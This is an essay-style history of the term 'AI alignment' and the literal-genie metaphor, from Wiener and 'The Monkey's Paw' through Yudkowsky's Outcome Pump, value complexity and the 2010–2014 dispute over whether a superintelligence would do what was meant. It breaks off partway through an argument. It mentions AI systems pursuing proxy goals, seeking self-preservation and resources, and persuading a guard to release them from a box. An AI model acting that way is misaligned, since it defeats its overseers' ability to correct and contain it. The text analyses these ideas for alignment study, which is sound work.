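# The origin of the term "AI alignment" and the genie metaphor on LessWrong

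## The literal wish and the terms needed to discuss it

AI alignment is the problem of getting an artificial intelligence to pursue what people intend, or what is good. Researchers disagree about whose intentions count and which good to pursue. The word "alignment" settled into this use around 2014. It is often accompanied by a much older metaphor of the machine as a genie that grants a wish as worded and not as meant. The best-known modern version of the metaphor comes from posts on LessWrong, an internet forum, and people still use it to explain quickly what could go wrong with a powerful machine.

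"The Monkey's Paw", a short horror story by the English writer W. W. Jacobs, contains the whole pattern of the literal wish. In the summary that the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), a sergeant-major back from India shows a working family a dried monkey's paw. A holy man has given it the power to grant three wishes to each of three owners. The father wishes for £200. Soon afterwards a man comes from the factory where the son works to say that the son has died in an accident there. The company accepts no responsibility but offers £200 as a consolation. The parents wish their son back, hear a knocking in the dark, guess that it is his ghost, and use the last wish to send it away.

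What went wrong depends on what kind of wish-granter the paw is. A literal wish-granter brings about whatever the words describe and is indifferent to everything else. The father did not mention his son, so the son's life has no bearing on how the money comes. A malicious wish-granter does consider the son's life, and picks the accident because it will hurt. A wish-granter that shares the wisher's values would find the £200 somewhere harmless, or refuse, without the father having to mention his son. Careful wording might be enough with a literal wish-granter, but it is useless against a malicious one, which will find another way to do harm, and it hardly matters with one that shares the wisher's values.

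The story is a less clear example of a literal wish than its reputation suggests. Jacobs's holy man made the paw to prove the folly of defying fate, which is closer to malice than to indifference. Literalness alone also does not explain the accident. £200 could reach a family in many ways, few of them fatal, and a granter that cares only about the money has no reason to prefer a death at the factory to a forgotten savings account. It would do that sort of damage only if the damaging way were the easiest, or if the wish were so large that granting it damaged everything nearby. Malice would explain why a genie chose a harmful way, but anyone who compares a machine to a literal genie has to explain why harmful ways should be common among those the machine will find.

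### A bottle factory

Three technical terms recur in discussions of the genie, and one example illustrates all of them. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, imagined a bottle factory running on a program for maximum productivity. The owner goes bankrupt with an enormous stock of unsellable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

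In an invented example, a bottle costs 10 pence to make and sells for 15, and customers will buy only one million of them. Making one million bottles costs £100,000 and brings in £150,000, so the owner gains £50,000. Making three million costs £300,000 but still brings in only £150,000, so he loses £150,000.

A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a number, so that an agent can prefer the outcome with the higher number. The factory's program scores outcomes by counting bottles, so the bigger plan scores three million and the smaller one scores one million. The owner would score them by profit, which reverses the ranking. The bottle count is a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what he wants. It was probably a good proxy for years, because more bottles meant more money while demand was strong. Profit is also a proxy, though a better one. If the cheapest plan involved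 dumping waste into the river his children drink from, the owner would realize that he had always cared about more than profit.

An optimiser is any process that searches for outcomes scoring high on some measure. It need not have a mind or desires. Wiener described a simple example, the chess and checkers programs of his day. For each legal move, such a program combines several considerations (pieces kept, pieces taken, freedom to move, command of the board) into a "figure of merit", then plays the move with the largest figure. He added that this is usually not the best move.

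A weak optimiser with a bad proxy is mostly a nuisance. If the factory could add only one extra shift a month, the owner would notice the full warehouse in time. Wiener thought that human beings had avoided the worst results of stating their purposes vaguely and partially because their techniques were too feeble to carry out those purposes thoroughly. On his view, better machinery makes a badly stated purpose more harmful, even if people state their purposes no worse than before.

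### LessWrong, MIRI, Yudkowsky and Russell

Eliezer Yudkowsky is a self-taught American writer and AI researcher. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute, a non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). LessWrong, a site built around his essays on how to reason well, opened in 2009. Some of those essays, including the ones about wishes, had first appeared on an earlier blog. The readers who gathered on LessWrong and at local meetings became known as the rationalist community. Many of them share Yudkowsky's belief that a machine much smarter than people could have bad consequences for people.

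Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the standard AI textbook with Peter Norvig. In his slides *AI: The Story So Far*, he observes that AI, economics, statistics, operations research and control theory all take the utility function as given. These disciplines study how to maximize the function and leave it to others to ask whether it is the right one, which in practice often nobody has done. Under the heading "Value misalignment", Russell cites King Midas, whose wish that everything he touched turn to gold also applied to his food, and quotes a sentence from Wiener's 1960 article.

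### Wiener's genies, 1949 to 1964

The comparison predates LessWrong. Wiener, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He kept returning to the wish tales for fifteen years, not always to make the same point.

The earliest version is in *The Machine Age* (Wiener, 1949), an article written for The New York Times about what a fully automated society might be like. The editor asked for a rewrite, the project lapsed, and the typescript stayed in the MIT archives until an independent scholar found it in December 2012. In a passage quoted in Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*, Wiener predicted that machines would do what people ask of them and not what they ought to ask, which is the literal genie. In lines from the same short draft that Vice reprinted, he also described a genie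 with a will of its own. He warned that any independence given to a learning machine is possible defiance of its makers' wishes, that the genie will not willingly return to its bottle, and that nobody should expect it to be well disposed.

Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) discusses decision-making machines for general readers. Its second edition (1954) sorts them into two types, each named after a story. A machine that cannot learn is of the "Monkey's Paw type". It is completely literal-minded, and Wiener argued that people should not let it decide their conduct unless they have first examined the laws of its action and found them acceptable. A machine that can learn is like the "Bottled Djinnee", after the tale in the *Arabian Nights* in which a fisherman unseals a jar and the spirit inside threatens to kill him. Such a machine "will in no way be obliged" to make the decisions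 its owners would have made, or even decisions they could accept.

Wiener describes the mechanism behind the second type a few pages earlier, in a discussion of chess. He distinguishes what a designer fixes in a learning machine, which he calls constraints, from what the designer leaves open to learning. If the rules of chess are fixed, the machine can learn new tactics and still play chess. Otherwise, it may change without notice into a machine that does a totally different task. The djinnee is a machine whose task is open to learning, not one that misunderstands its instructions.

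In that book, Wiener discussed a proposal by a Dominican friar, Père Dubarle, for a machine that would govern whole states. He thought the machine was far too crude to seize control on its own, but he feared that a group of people might use one like it to control everyone else. He complained that his own country had plenty of "know-how" but very little "know-what", the ability to settle what its purposes should be. The moral he drew from both the paw and the djinnee was that a person who hands a decision to a machine remains responsible for it. He thought the same was true of handing a decision to a government bureau, an army or a corporation, which he counted as machines made of flesh and blood.

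By the time of the 1960 article, which began as a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, the machines were less crude. After 10 to 20 hours of play, a checkers program that learned from its own games could beat the man who had programmed it. Wiener used this to dispute the assumption that only what people have put into a machine can come out of it. His argument depends on speed. People steer by feedback, which means they act, see what happens and correct. A machine that works faster than its owners can follow may finish the job before they understand what job it is doing, and being able to switch it off doesn't help if they don't yet know that they should. The bottle factory illustrates this, and so does the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to carry water and cannot recall the spell that stops it.

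Wiener then warned, in a sentence that Russell and many others quote, that if people use a machine whose operation they cannot interrupt, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really desire, and not "a colorful imitation of it". "Colorful imitation" is a fair description of a proxy objective. Russell's slide omits that phrase, along with Wiener's reason why people cannot intervene, which is that the action is too fast and irrevocable. Both versions keep the condition that people cannot effectively interfere with the machine. The warning therefore applies only to machines that nobody can stop in time, which makes it easier to defend than a claim about every machine with a wrong purpose.

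In this article, Wiener now presents the wish tales as a group based on the assumption that magic is literal-minded, and he includes the fisherman's genie among them. That genie doesn't belong in the group, because it neither grants a wish nor twists anyone's words. It has vowed to kill the man who frees it. Wiener still discusses the idea of a machine that acts on its own, but he does so through a comparison with slavery, not a wish story. He says that masters want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience are incompatible.

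Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* in September 1960. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that a machine has no will and that, malfunctions aside, nothing comes out of it that has not been put in. Any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules. This is a serious answer to the comparison with the djinnee, but it does little to answer the comparison with the monkey's paw, which also carried out exactly what the father asked for when he wished for £200. Samuel may not have noticed how much he conceded by allowing for "subsidiary intentions". Russell's slides list two that would help with almost any goal, staying in existence and acquiring more resources, and no programmer has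 to write either of them down.

Wiener's fullest treatment is in *God and Golem, Inc.*, where he tells the stories of the jinni, the apprentice and the paw at length. He takes them all to show that magic, if it works at all, delivers the wish as spoken, "not what you should have asked for or what you intend". He then says that automation may be expected to be similarly literal-minded, "and in particular" automation in which the devices learn. Ten years earlier, he had used learning to distinguish the djinnee from the paw, but here he likens learning machines to the paw.

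In Wiener's example, a learning machine set to win a war game by the rules will pursue that victory whatever the losses, even the extermination of its own side, unless the definition of victory includes that side's survival. The machine learns how to win, but the programmer's definition of winning stays fixed. The two books can be reconciled by the distinction Wiener had drawn for chess, since a machine that learns only its tactics will obey literally, while one that can also learn its task may end up doing something nobody asked for. He never says this himself, and a reader who knows only the later book would think that learning makes no difference.

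Wiener's precautions in 1964 follow from the risk that a machine will grant a wish literally. He wants people in the feedback loop, so that they can compare the results with what they hoped for along the way and turn back. He says he would not care to ride in the first self-steering car unless it had a handle that let him take over when it headed for a tree. He considers fail-safe devices worth having for dangers that somebody has already understood, but of very little use otherwise.

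Wiener's machine never misunderstands its instructions in these texts. It either obeys them literally or makes decisions of its own. He comes closest to describing a misunderstanding in 1960, when he remarks that results will be unsatisfactory if communication about the purpose is incomplete, but there the fault lies in what people leave out. The distinction matters in practice because a cleverer machine could correct a misunderstanding, but it would not help the owner of the bottle factory if it still measured success by the number of bottles.

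It is hard to say how much of this reached LessWrong. In a post there, *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, a reader compares passages from the article with themes familiar on the forum, matches some of them with Yudkowsky's "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", and is struck by the overlap. The overlap does not show that Wiener influenced Yudkowsky, since both may have drawn on the same fairy tales. The 1949 typescript cannot have been a source for essays that Yudkowsky wrote years before anyone found it.

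In his passages about wishes, Wiener writes of purposes, goals and wishes, but never of alignment. In 2007 Yudkowsky gave the image of the literal wish a new form with the Outcome Pump, an imaginary device that makes a chosen outcome more probable but understands nothing. "Alignment" came into use about seven years later, in exchanges between MIRI and Russell. The term and the image therefore have separate histories, which leaves the questions of where writers first combined them and what the image then contributed.

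## Friendly AI and Yudkowsky's posts about wishes, 2001–2009

Before "alignment" came into use, Yudkowsky called the aim of his work "Friendly AI". *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defined this as the production of actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The definition concerns behaviour, so a Friendly AI need not copy the human instinct for friendship, as long as its actions are roughly what people would call friendly.

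Yudkowsky also required the behaviour to last. He thought that an AI able to improve itself might pass human intelligence very quickly, so he ruled out any design that relied on the AI staying limited or believing something false, because it might work well for a while and then fail completely. As a precaution, he also assumed that nobody could restrain the AI by force. Wiener had limited his 1960 warning to machines that people cannot stop in time, and Yudkowsky treated that as the standard case.

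He was less definite about which actions are friendly. His usual short answer included "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", but he added that the phrase would make sense to other people and not to a young AI. In one example, two parties on an imaginary planet, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. Yudkowsky said a perfectly Friendly traffic controller would direct cars to whichever side minimized accidents. It would act on the parties' shared wish for fewer accidents rather than on either party's demand.

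In the same document, Yudkowsky calls wish tales "Devil's Contract" scenarios and treats them as an objection to be answered. He describes them as "mostly anthropomorphic", presumably because a devil who hunts for loopholes has human motives that a machine would lack. In his example, a sceptic hears a one-paragraph definition of Friendliness and imagines an AI that is asked to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and exterminates humanity while turning the whole Solar System into computing material. Yudkowsky answers that the story moves an audience only because everyone listening, including the sceptic, already knows that this is unfriendly. People use complicated mental machinery to make that judgement, and if somebody could build an AI that fully understood the machinery, there might be no need to compromise on the design.

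Six years later Yudkowsky told a similar story himself. By then he thought a wish-granter had to share people's judgements, not just understand them, to be safe.

### Fred and the two boxes

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asked what a Friendly AI should try to achieve. He expected the essay to stay current for about a month, but according to a note in the text, it was out of date in two days. He thought choosing the aim was easier than designing a machine that could hold any chosen aim without automatically wiping out the human species.

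He gave two examples of how that could go wrong. If users pressed a reward button whenever an AI pleased them, the AI might fill the solar system with ever larger stored numbers representing its total reward. If programmers trained an AI to make humans smile, it might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. In both cases the AI pursues a proxy objective that fitted its training, rather than a badly worded wish.

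To explain what the aim should be, Yudkowsky introduced Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this could tell him, open both boxes, hand him box B or quietly move the diamond into box A. Handing him the empty box because he asked for it would not help him. Fred's decision is to take box A, but in a sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this second want his volition. He advises anyone who finds a bottle with three wishes in it to lock it away "unless the genie pays attention to your volition, not just your decision".

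Wiener had already distinguished what people ask of a machine from what they ought to ask. Yudkowsky tried to turn the latter into something a machine could work out. In Fred's case that is easy, because Fred is wrong about only one fact. In a harder case, Fred has decided to kill a man called Steve and says it is to protect others. His real reason is hatred, which he believes can never justify killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would not count the murder as part of Fred's volition, because the person Fred hopes to become would be horrified by it.

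Coherent extrapolated volition applies the same treatment to all of humanity. Yudkowsky defines it as what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, had become the people they hoped to be and had matured further together. The machine would act only where these extrapolated wishes converge. He meant this as a first procedure, not a permanent government. The machine would use it to find out what humanity wanted, which might be to replace the procedure.

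Yudkowsky named three quantities that limit how far anyone could trust an extrapolated wish. Spread is unpredictability: Fred may have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred would not want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't get one. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the present Fred, who might agree at once, agree after years of education or find it incomprehensible. When spread and muddle grew too large, Yudkowsky wanted a young Friendly AI to call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess.

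Extrapolating everyone's wishes does not guarantee a decent result. Yudkowsky conceded that if only 20% of people turned out to care about being nice, the other 80% might vote for rules that the 20% would find appalling. He considered letting a "Last Judge" look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it before the machine acted. He would also have allowed the programmers at least three tries, "three being the traditional number", and called anyone who needed more than three wishes incompetent.

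Yudkowsky accepted these risks because he thought that writing down a short list of moral principles was worse. He imagined human psychology as a utility function that is the sum of 245 parts, U₁ to U₂₄₅. (He said that it does not really work this way, and the number 245 is only an illustration.) Ten commandments might give the machine rough versions of the first ten parts. It would then disregard U₁₁ to U₂₄₅ entirely, and might, for example, keep people from harm at the expense of their liberty. Human students can manage with ten commandments because they already have the other 235 parts.

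The essay also describes a genie that understands the danger. It would warn Fred about his wish, but grant it once he indignantly told it to stop talking back and obey. Yudkowsky saw little moral difference between giving Fred such a genie and shooting him. So by 2004 he already thought that a genie could kill the wisher even if it understood the danger better than he did.

### The Outcome Pump

In November 2007 Yudkowsky put most of this into a story about a fire, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. Well over a hundred later posts and comments link to it, some from 2026. The post begins by sorting genies into three kinds: those to whom a person can safely say "I wish for you to do what I should wish for", those with whom no wish is safe, and those that are not very powerful or intelligent.

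The genie in the story is a pocket device called the Outcome Pump. It contains a tiny time machine that keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome occurs. If the user connects it to a coin, chooses heads and flips, the coin comes up heads. The pump cannot violate the laws of physics, and if the chosen outcome is too unlikely, the time machine breaks down before it occurs. Because the pump has no mind, it cannot misunderstand a request, resent its owner or look for loopholes, so the 2001 complaint about anthropomorphic devils does not apply to it.

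The user is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and the user's elderly mother is inside. The pump does not accept English, but it has scanners and can match patterns. The user holds up a photograph of the mother, lets the pump pick out her whole body, and makes a reset less likely the farther she is from the centre of the building. A moment later the gas main explodes and throws her shattered body high into the air, which scores very well on the measure the user entered.

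Yudkowsky attributes the mistake partly to the limits of the user's imagination. A human helper might save the mother or pretend not to hear, but neither the helper nor the user would think of blowing up the building. People never consider plans they would find abhorrent, so "get my mother out of the building" sounds much safer than it is. He compares the user to some early biologists who expected that natural selection for small populations would lead animals to restrain their own breeding. When experimenters imposed that kind of selection in the laboratory, it produced cannibalism, especially of immature females. This is the post's best evidence from outside fiction, because laboratory selection is a real optimiser with no mind.

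Forbidding explosions does not fix the wish. If the user makes a reset almost certain whenever the building's materials spread over too large a volume, the mother instead falls out of a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky writes a mock wish that tries to close such gaps by ruling out exploding the building, letting the walls crumble until the building has no boundaries, and waiting for a rescue worker to carry out the body after the fire. He compares this to teaching a machine arithmetic by entering one sum after another. A person needs no stored rule about gas mains to reject the explosion, because they foresee that the mother would die and don't want that. Each new exception records one more of these judgements but doesn't enable the pump to make them, so the user would always have to add more exceptions.

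The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button. Every wish automatically includes a press of the button as a terrible outcome, so the pump is very unlikely to do anything that leads the user to press it. In the story, the user is reaching for the button when a burning beam falls and kills them. The pump makes a press unlikely, but a press is only a proxy for regret, and the user's death also prevents it.

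### Complexity of value

Yudkowsky then asks what the user did want. The mother should live, uninjured and not traumatized. The user would accept losing the family dog to save her, but would prefer to keep it. The user would not sacrifice another person to save her, but might wonder about sacrificing a convicted murderer, or about a murderer who died trying to save her. It is also unclear whether saving her would justify losing every copy of a Bach fugue, or whether a frozen head is a person.

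This is his case for the complexity of value, the claim that human values have no short complete description. He states it using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output, in this case all the judgements a person would make. Such a program exists because a brain is finite, but it need not be short. He concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". Nobody can tell in advance which values a wish will need, because nobody can foresee every path a genie might take. A safe genie must therefore share the values that led the person to make the wish, which would make the wish unnecessary.

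In a 2024 comment under the post, he suggested that the length might be a few tens of thousands of bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. He was confident only that it was between a hundred and a billion bits, and he thought the problem was much the same anywhere in that range. Even a morality a billion bits long would take up only 125 megabytes, which is easy to store, but nobody knows what to write.

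The list of dilemmas is persuasive evidence that people care about many things, but weaker evidence that those things have no short common source. Many rules of chess strategy follow from a few rules of the game, and some moral philosophers think that the dog, the murderer and the fugue all matter only through their effects on happiness. Yudkowsky denies this in one sentence of the post, without giving an argument.

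One reader observed that the hard cases may not matter much. A genie choosing between 200 years of life with a 20% chance of a painful death and 201 years with a 21% chance might choose wrongly, but the reader would hardly mind, because the preference was so slight. The reader would mind very much if a genie granted a long life by turning them into a fungal colony, but that preference is easy to predict. If mistakes matter little wherever human preferences are unclear, a genie could lack much of a person's morality and still be good enough to ask for wishes.

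Another reader doubted that shared values would make a genie safe. People's judgements were good guides within the range of choices they used to have. Taste, for example, once pointed towards healthy food, but it does so less now that manufacturers can search for whatever tastes best. A genie would search a far larger range, and the things it found might win people's approval without having the good qualities that approval used to indicate. In 2004 Yudkowsky would have answered that the genie should use the judgements people would make if they knew more, but the wish would then depend on how well somebody could extrapolate those judgements.

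### How likely is the explosion?

The story leaves it unclear why the pump should choose an explosion when firefighters are so much more common. A formula helps here, although Yudkowsky does not write one down. For each possible outcome, take its prior probability, which is how likely it would be without the pump, and the chance that the pump resets time if it happens. Then:

new probability ∝ prior probability × (1 − reset probability)

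The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Each outcome's actual probability is its product divided by the sum of all the products. The formula follows from how the pump works. On any run, the product on the right is the chance that the outcome happens and time does not then reset. If time does reset, the next run has the same chances, so only the relative sizes of the products matter.

Yudkowsky's coin example confirms it. He sets the reset probability at 99% for heads and 1% for tails. Multiplying the probability of each side by its probability of no reset gives 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 for heads and 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495 for tails, which matches his odds of 99 to 1 in favour of tails.

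These figures for the fire are invented. Without the pump, the mother has a 98.99% chance of staying inside, a 1% chance of rescue and a 0.01% chance that an explosion throws her out. The pass rate is 1 minus the reset probability. One wish requires only that she be outside within a few minutes, and the other favors outcomes in which she is farther from the building, as in the story.

| Outcome | Prior probability | Pass rate, "outside" | New probability | Pass rate, distance | New probability |
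|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays inside | 98.99% | 0 | 0% | 1 in 10¹² | under 0.001% |
| Rescued | 1% | 1 | 99% | 1 in 10⁶ | 9% |
| Thrown out by an explosion | 0.01% | 1 | 1% | 1 in 10³ | 91% |

Both wishes leave out the mother's life, her health and everything else the user cares about. The simpler wish still works 99 times out of 100, because rescues are a hundred times as common as explosions and the pump is equally likely to reset either. The distance wish makes an explosion a thousand times as likely as a rescue to escape a reset, so an explosion becomes the more likely outcome despite being rarer. With these figures, the disaster depends on both leaving out values and favoring extreme outcomes.

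A gentler reward for distance would not necessarily help. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the mother is 5 metres from the centre if she stays inside, 30 metres if firefighters rescue her and 150 metres if she is blown up. If the pass rate is proportional to distance, she stays inside 94% of the time, because the reward is too weak to overcome the odds against leaving. If it rises with the fifth power of distance, she is blown up 97% of the time. Powers in between give her at most about a 39% chance of rescue. The "outside" wish gives her a much better chance because it stops rewarding distance once she is out.

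The regret button also seems more effective when its effect is calculated than it does in the story. Suppose the user would always press it after an explosion if able to, and never after a rescue. If one explosion in ten leaves the user dead or helpless, the button cuts the probability of an explosion under the distance wish from 91% to about 50%. If only one in a thousand did so, rescue would be 100 times as likely as an explosion. But the only explosions that remain are those that leave the user dead or helpless, so the falling beam is not just bad luck.

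Several readers reached the main point without the arithmetic. One argued under the post that the pump favours probable events, so as the user adds conditions, good ways of meeting them eventually become more likely than bad ones. A later reader said that Yudkowsky was wrong to call every wish unsafe, since only wishes for very improbable things are. This reader compared the pump to a quantilizer, a later design for a machine that picks at random from the better ordinary options instead of searching for the best one.

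One reader replied that the pump's probabilities come from physics, not from anyone's experience of fires. Once the user presses Enter, only a few minutes remain, and it may be too late for a fire engine to arrive through any likely sequence of events. This reader guessed that the pump would favour whatever required the smallest physical changes, and that a chain reaction leading to an explosion would need less change than an early fire engine. Another reader thought the smallest changes were more likely to corrupt the pump's sensors or alter a firefighter's decision, since both are sensitive to tiny disturbances. If the pump draws from such a strange distribution, this reader added, much of the blame belongs to the machine rather than the wish. Neither view can be confirmed from the story, and the formula applies to both, with different prior probabilities.

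Even so, a wish can go wrong without any reward for extremes. In the table, the wish has a deadline of a few minutes. Without that deadline, the mother who "stays inside" will also leave the building eventually, when somebody carries out her body, which the pump will count as success. With the same figures, about 99% of the outcomes that satisfy the wish are then deaths. Yudkowsky's mock wish includes this case, which is more instructive than the explosion because it is ordinary.

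There are therefore two answers to why a literal wish-granter would do harm, which "The Monkey's Paw" left unexplained. The most common way for the wish to come true may already be harmful. Otherwise, something has to favour rare and extreme outcomes strongly enough to overcome their rarity. The distance wish does this because moving the mother farther away always satisfies it better.

Some readers tried to avoid describing the rescue by making the pump reset time unless the user enters a long password, which the user would do only when satisfied with the result. A stroke might make the user enter it anyway, or someone might force them to, but one reader thought that even a spontaneous rewiring of the user's brain was far less likely than a proper rescue. The proposal fits Yudkowsky's claim that a safe wish needs a whole morality, because the pump relies on the user's own. But nobody has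 to write that morality down, so the complexity of value is a smaller obstacle than his conclusion implies. The proposal still fails if the user cannot see the harm when entering the password, or if the pump optimizes so strongly for approval that fooling or coercing the user becomes the easiest way to get it.

### What the picture assumes

Yudkowsky points out in a note of May 2024 that the example in the post is not about an AI at all. Most readers have taken it as a picture of one anyway, and he himself used it in a larger argument about what people would have to get a superintelligence to want. As a picture of an AI, it assumes the following:

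- The goal comes from outside. The pump wants nothing until the user enters a measure of success.
- The goal is fixed. The pump does not revise the measure when the result is horrible, and the user has no time to.
- The search is practically unlimited. Every physically possible path is open to the pump, including those that no person would think of, until the time machine breaks down.
- The machine and the user share no background. The pump has a photograph, a scan and a distance, and nothing else tells it what a rescue is.
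- There is one wish, and nobody can take it back. The user cannot practise on a smaller fire, and the regret button is the only safeguard.

The bottle factory's goal is just as fixed, but the factory can only make bottles and its owner had months to stop it, so he is the only person in town who is ruined. The example shows how much the outcome depends on the search and on the single wish.

When the post was new, a reader called Eric objected to its assumption of a single wish. He wrote that people design technology for a purpose, rather than finding it lying in the street, and improve it at each stage so that users can get the effect they want. No customer, he added, would pay for a pump that killed the customer's family. Yudkowsky answered that a powerful enough pump could wish more powerful pumps into existence. He argued that at some point the genie would become stronger than its makers,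 what had worked before would no longer work, and trial and error could not control that change.

His answer depends on a forecast of how machines will improve. If they improve gradually and people can correct each version, Eric's ordinary engineering should remove many of the bad wishes before they matter, but if one machine gets far beyond its makers' control before they notice the flaw, the fire is a better comparison. The story describes what happens to someone who gets only one attempt, and it doesn't show which case is more likely.

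### Later posts and a story

Yudkowsky dropped or changed some of these assumptions over the next fifteen months. In "Magical Categories" (August 2008), the machine learns its goal from examples, so nobody has to put a wish into words. The post returns to his 2004 example of smiling faces. Programmers show a machine pictures of happy people and hope it will learn to value happiness. But the pictures also fit other categories, including tiny molecular smiley faces, and the machine cannot tell from them which category the programmers meant.

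Yudkowsky retold an old and possibly apocryphal story about army researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. The photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny days, so the network learned to recognize the weather instead. He called a category "magical" if it seems simple only because people apply their own values without noticing. "Happy" is one example. A commenter on the post about wishes later gave another example, the instruction not to "affect" anything. Every action affects something, and only a person's goals determine which effects count.

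In "Value is Fragile" (January 2009), Yudkowsky argued that a future shaped by minds without detailed human values would contain almost nothing worthwhile, even if only a small part of those values were missing. In his best-known example, a mind that has almost every human value but never gets bored might spend the rest of time replaying one perfect experience.

The claim that value is fragile is stronger than the claim that it is complex. A photograph also takes a long description, but it is still recognizable after losing many pixels. Value is fragile only if a single gap ruins nearly everything, which happens in the example because the mind has complete control over the future and a drive to perfect what it controls. A mind with less power, or one that stopped when things were good enough, could lack boredom and do far less damage. The reader who feared the fungal colony had given another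 reason for doubt, since some gaps would hardly bother anyone.

In the short story "Failed Utopia #4-2", from the same month, the machine gets much more right. A man wakes to find that an AI has separated the world's men and women and given each person a companion designed to suit them. He is safe and healthy, but he has lost his wife. The AI's maker had written a list of precautions against bad wishes, and the story shows that such a list can achieve a lot and still miss something people care about.

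Yudkowsky did not consider this the most likely way to fail. In the 2004 essay, he discussed "With Folded Hands", a story in which robots protect people from all harm and leave them no liberty. He thought that anyone careless enough to choose such a goal would probably also get the engineering wrong, and that most such people would simply kill everybody.

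## Would an intelligent genie know what was meant? The dispute of 2010–2014

The Outcome Pump understands nothing, so it could not have known what its user meant, but a superintelligence (a machine far more intelligent than any person) presumably would. Between about 2010 and 2014, people on and around LessWrong argued over whether knowing this would make a superintelligence safe.

### The Golem Genie

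In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), Muehlhauser and Helm, who both worked for MIRI, described a genie with no common sense. It announces that it will return in fifty years, when people must give it a consistent set of moral principles. It will enforce these throughout the universe until the end of time, and nobody can amend them. If people have nothing ready, it will adopt the first logically coherent moral theory that anyone states to it.

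They called it the Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly what its owner says. In one story, a golem polishes a dish until it is as thin as paper. Two properties make the genie dangerous. "Superpower" means it can reshape reality in unexpected ways. "Literalness" means it recognizes only precise specifications of rules and values, so it acts in ways that people find contrary to common sense.

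Muehlhauser and Helm then replaced the genie with a machine and considered what it would do under different moral theories. Under hedonistic utilitarianism, which values only pleasure, the machine might fill its surroundings with tiny digital minds that repeat a single, maximally pleasant experience. Under negative utilitarianism, which aims to minimize suffering, it would painlessly kill everyone. If the aim is to satisfy human desires, the machine might find it easier to rewire people so that they want only to lie quietly on the ground. No world could satisfy all their present desires, because a person's desires often contradict each other and conflict with other people's. Rules work no better, since even "never harm humans" gives no answer when every option, including doing nothing, harms somebody.

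They concluded that nobody had yet found a moral theory that people would want a machine to enforce everywhere. They still had hopes for theories based on what people would want under better conditions, such as Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition.

These examples go wrong for different reasons. Negative utilitarianism recommends painless extinction, as philosophers had pointed out by 1958, and even a genie with excellent common sense would reach that result if it sincerely adopted the theory. Maximizing pleasure can instead go wrong because of how pleasure is defined. Muehlhauser and Helm consider a programmer who defines it by the "pleasure gloss" that certain brain regions add to a sensation. A machine could then add as much gloss as possible to the experience of lying still. Many people who value pleasure would say they had meant something else, and a genie that understood them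 might help. The dispute that followed was almost entirely about cases like this.

### Too clever to misunderstand

In 2006, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard objected to Yudkowsky's story about tiny smiley faces, writing that it required an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. Richard Loosemore quotes this reply in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* and thinks most lay people would agree with it.

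Loosemore, an AI researcher, became the most persistent defender of the objection. He first made it in an essay, "The Fallacy of Dumb Superintelligence", and then in a paper about what he called the Maverick Nanny. The website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies published a version of the paper in July 2014, and he posted another on LessWrong in 2015. The Nanny scenario comes from a New Yorker article by the psychologist Gary Marcus, who imagined that an all-powerful computer built to maximize human pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip.

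Alexander Kruel, a blogger who often criticized MIRI, made the objection harder to dismiss. He imagined an AI in a sealed box that must persuade its guard to release it. The AI could hardly succeed without understanding well what the guard values and what the guard's words mean. Kruel asked why such a machine would act on a reading of "minimize human suffering" that it knew nobody had intended.

A reader of Yudkowsky's post about wishes argued that the genie blows up the building because it is clueless, whereas a superintelligence must know that "make paperclips" means "make paperclips without killing anyone". The reader concluded that programmers could tell it to make paperclips in the way they mean. They could also question it about its plan first and make the wish only if they liked the answer.

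Together, these arguments imply that a dangerous genie is unlikely. A machine needs to understand people to outwit them, and "make people happy" is much easier to understand than the motives of a suspicious guard. A machine able to outwit its guards should therefore understand the instruction and be easy to instruct, and a machine too limited to understand it should be easy to stop.

### "The genie knows, but doesn't care"

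Rob Bensinger, a LessWrong writer who later worked for MIRI, answered in September 2013 with an essay whose title became a slogan, "The genie knows, but doesn't care". He agreed that a superintelligence would understand the wish, perhaps better than the person who made it, but he denied that this would make it want to grant what the person meant. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. A machine acts on the goal in its code. Its knowledge affects how it pursues that goal.
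2. Knowing what people meant is knowledge like any other, so it does not by itself change the goal.
3. Programmers have to write the goal for an early version of the machine, the "seed", before any machine is intelligent enough to understand what they mean.
4. Programmers do not understand human values, or meaning, well enough to write the right goal. Nor can they write "do what we mean" in code.
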